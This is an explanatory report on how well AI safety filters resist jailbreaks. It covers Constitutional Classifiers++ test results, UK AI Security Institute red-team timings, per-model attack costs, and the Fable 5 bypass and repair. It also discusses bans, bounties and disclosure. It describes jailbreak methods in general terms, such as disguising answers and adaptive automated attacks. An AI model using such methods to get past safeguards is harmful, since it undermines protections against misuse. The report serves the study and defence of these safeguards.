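A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had testers attack four more versions. The testers now had eight questions, and the researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unfiltered model's answers.

| Version | High-risk attacks found | Testers' queries | Ordinary requests refused | Cost of filtering, compared with the first version |
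|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Four of the attacks on the first version were universal jailbreaks, which took 27 hours each on average to find. The second version had one, which took 100 hours. Paid testers found none for the last two versions, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the third version with substantial effort and automated tools.

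Better detection explains much of the improvement. The first version checked questions and answers separately, so attackers could have the model disguise an answer so that it looked harmless without the question. The later versions check the two together. The final version also has a simple detector that uses the model's internal activity. This detector adds almost no computation, because the model has already done most of the calculation, and it tends to make different mistakes from the ordinary filter.

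Anthropic ran all four versions on its own servers, so hiding the weights can't explain why some did better than others. Secrecy may still have helped the newer versions a little. Anyone attacking the first version could read the 2025 paper about that design, but Anthropic had not yet published its paper on the later ones. Testing each version against attackers who know its design and attackers who don't would show how much of the difference came from secrecy.

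The number of successful attacks is also small. If the final version were no better than the first, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were only as good as the second or third version, that chance would be nearly 50%. The lower cost is therefore much more certain than the gain in security over those two versions.

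Even a successful jailbreak can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested a model on difficult science questions, disguised using the methods of two attacks. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one method and to 49% with the other. This gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance less.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests many companies' models and has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested, though the time this takes varies widely. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a method that was already public. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new method.

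This fortyfold difference comes from two unnamed systems in one of the best-defended fields, so it doesn't show how fast safeguards in general improved. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says it took five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. In 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some companies may therefore have extended strong protection beyond biology, though the tests may not be comparable.

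The institute credits the progress to extra layers of protection, including training models to refuse and monitoring conversations as they happen, and to companies' efforts to find and repair jailbreaks quickly. It does not mention secrecy. Smarter models also don't seem to be safer by default, since models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

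In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reports how much it cost, rather than how long it took, to attack four leading models under identical conditions. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000. All four companies keep their models' weights private, so keeping weights secret evidently does little by itself. A cost of $14,000 would stop a casual attacker but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

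Newer models still fail occasionally. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker who keeps making similar attempts would probably need more.

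*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of them. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successful attacks adapted to the model's replies. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert labor may therefore soon be a poor measure of these filters' strength, as they were for the 2021 WhibOx programs.

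### Repairing a filter

When a company learns of a new jailbreak, it can retrain its filter. One example is rarely enough, because the filter might learn to recognize only that wording. The company can generate more examples using the method of Sharma and colleagues, who gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and had it write new attacks, including long conversations. They trained the filter on these attacks and many harmless requests, so that it would not just learn to block everything unusual. Because the rules are in ordinary language, the company can also add a new kind of harm to the list and generate examples of it.

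Repairing a filter after a jailbreak is reported should stop that jailbreak and close variants of it. The repair provides lasting security only if attackers can't reuse the idea behind the jailbreak in a form the filter hasn't seen.

Some developers don't make even the basic repair. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also by FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every field tested. The UK AI Security Institute points out that when a model's weights are public, users can also switch off any separate filter, and the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

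Companies seldom publish how long repairs take. A dispute over Claude Fable 5 produced one of the few dated cases.

### Fable 5's first three weeks

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Before the release, company staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organizations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the institute had made early progress toward one, according to *Anthropic Pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After a US Government Directive*.

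On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a retrained filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

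Whether the original filter lasted three days depends on what counts as a break. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) counted this jailbreak as one. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had deliberately set the filter to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past it would still be far from anything dangerous. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak got through only part of this safety margin, and the filter had not yet failed to block dangerous requests.

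The 19 days between shutdown and return are also an imperfect measure of repair time, because they include negotiations with the government and nobody could use the bypass while the model was off. A company that kept its service running would have a stronger reason to hurry, but its users would be exposed until the repair was done. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find another.

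The repair made the service worse for some honest users because the new filter wrongly flagged more ordinary coding and debugging, although Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Companies can sometimes reduce such disruption later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update to a different filter cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%.

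### Making attempts costly

A hosted service can keep a record of every attempt. Anthropic stores Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this has real downsides with customers. Once the company learns of a jailbreak, it can search those records for other people who used it.

Finding a jailbreak tends to leave plenty of evidence. The testers who attacked Cunningham and colleagues' final version sent about 114 queries an hour. At that rate, the 30 hours they took to find their one high-risk attack would have left about 3,400 queries in the logs. Unlike authorized testers, a real attacker risks losing accounts or attracting the police, and so would probably have to work more slowly.

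Bans matter most when opening a new account is hard. Suppose an attacker has a 1.4% chance of success per attempt, and a tenth of failures lead to a ban. The attacker has about a 12% chance of succeeding before being banned with one account, and about 73% with ten. Identity checks like those for South Korean gamers would make each new account harder to get.

A company that bans people too readily will also punish honest users. Cunningham and colleagues' final filter refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. If nearly all of those were honest and errors were spread evenly, an honest user who sent 1,000 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Waiting for three alarms before a ban would reduce the chance to 1.4%, or 14,000 in every million such users. But errors aren't spread evenly, because biologists and security researchers would set off far more alarms than most people. A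 company therefore needs to look at what users were doing before it bans them.

False accusations could have consequences beyond a lost account. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which the US commerce secretary said Anthropic had agreed to notify the government of malicious activity. Such reporting should deter some attackers, but it also makes it more important to avoid accusing innocent users.

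Bounties give people who find jailbreaks a reason to report them. Anthropic started one for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned. Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Judging by Park and Park's model, such payments should attract more people who report flaws and fewer who only want to exploit them.

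Bounties may become too small to attract skilled testers as filters improve. Testers spent 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk attack. If that attack earned $15,000, the average reward would be less than $9 an hour. Companies can pay for partial successes, as Sharma and colleagues did, or employ testers. Otherwise, a bounty program may receive few reports because skilled testers have left for better-paid work.

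### What companies tell outsiders

Anthropic publishes far more about its filters than antivirus vendors or game companies do about their defenses. The two papers describe how the filters work and how the company trained them, and the first includes the full constitutions. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic also published a detailed list of the hacking-related requests its filters should block or allow. It publishes its models' instructions, so it doesn't treat people who extract them as a security problem. But it keeps the filters' weights private, and Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method "to preserve system security".

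Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Attackers in Nasr and colleagues' experiment did better when they knew how the defense worked. Honest users need to know what the filter blocks but have little use for its weights. Secrecy can also protect the public while a company repairs the filter, especially when only the company and a tester it trusts know about the jailbreak.

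Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks adds up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. On the last measure, a public technique gets the highest score, and one that a trusted tester keeps confidential gets zero. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a shared rating system in November.

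A low score for a confidential technique is reasonable only if nobody else has found it. Three parties reported the same PHP flaw, which shows that others may already know a technique thought to be confidential. Anthropic's scale partly allows for such mistakes by letting reviewers raise a calculated rating if they think it understates the risk, though they cannot lower one.

The best argument for disclosure is that without it, outsiders can't check what companies claim. Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have bypassed Fable 5, and Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* pointed out that neither account could be confirmed because there was no full public record of what the researcher had done. Outsiders also find mistakes that the designers miss. During Sharma and colleagues' contest, one report looked like a universal jailbreak but turned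 out to involve a programming error. The service had been sending users up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer, which even a perfect filter would not have prevented.

Disclosure helps other developers too. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimum standard for safeguards that includes only defenses at least one leading developer already uses. Nobody could write such a standard if developers kept the general design of their defenses secret. Some companies probably have a lot to gain from copying their rivals' defenses, since their own models cost under $300 to break.

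A company can avoid part of this dispute by showing its filters privately to expert reviewers. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its models and safeguards, and says it will share repaired filters for independent testing. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic worked together on biological misuse and found dozens of weaknesses, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. These reviewers can learn much more than the public without giving attackers the details.

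But private review leaves the public dependent on what reviewers and companies choose to reveal. A US government testing center examined both versions of Fable 5's filter, but Anthropic announced the center's verdict that they were "extraordinarily strong". The UK institute did not name the two systems in its fortyfold comparison, so customers couldn't use the result to choose the safer one. Publishing the hours spent, the number of testers and the kind of access they had would let outsiders judge a filter without learning how to break it.

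Companies must also decide what to tell users whose requests they restrict. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against people using it to build competing models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the service would quietly make the model less effective at such work. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hiding the safeguards would have made it harder for competitors to learn what triggered them, but honest developers would also have received worse work without knowing why. Anthropic soon made the safeguards visible while keeping the same underlying filter, and it apologized for "the wrong tradeoff", according to Tech Jack Solutions.

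### Breaks that nobody reports

Almost all of these figures come from people who wanted to report their success. A person planning an attack with a biological weapon would have good reason to stay quiet and might need the jailbreak only once. When a company says that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, the claim covers only the testers and attackers it knows about. Logs are of limited help because the filter doesn't flag a successful jailbreak. To find one, the company has to notice something else about the conversation or recognize the method later.

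A filter that protects well against common harms can still protect poorly against rare, catastrophic ones. If it stops 99% of attempts at online fraud, it probably prevents most of the fraud that people would otherwise commit with the model. If 1,000 people a year sought help with a biological weapon, a filter that stopped 99% of them would still let ten through. To keep the yearly chance of any of them succeeding below 1%, the filter would have to limit each person's chance to about one in 100,000.

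No contest held so far could demonstrate that. Even if all 405 people invited to Sharma and colleagues' contest had seriously tried and failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.7% per person. But most would-be attackers are much less skilled than these testers, and someone who gets the answers still needs materials, equipment and practice.

A filter on a leading model may also do much good for only a limited time. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that models with public weights are four to eight months behind the best private ones. Once an unprotected model can give the same dangerous help, attackers no longer need to break the filter. Anthropic's jailbreak rating scale illustrates this with Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have received a high rating, but today it would get zero, because every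 scanner detects the flaw. The institute calls the time before dangerous abilities become widely available an "adaptation buffer". How much this buffer helps depends on what people do during it, such as repairing software or preparing for disease outbreaks.
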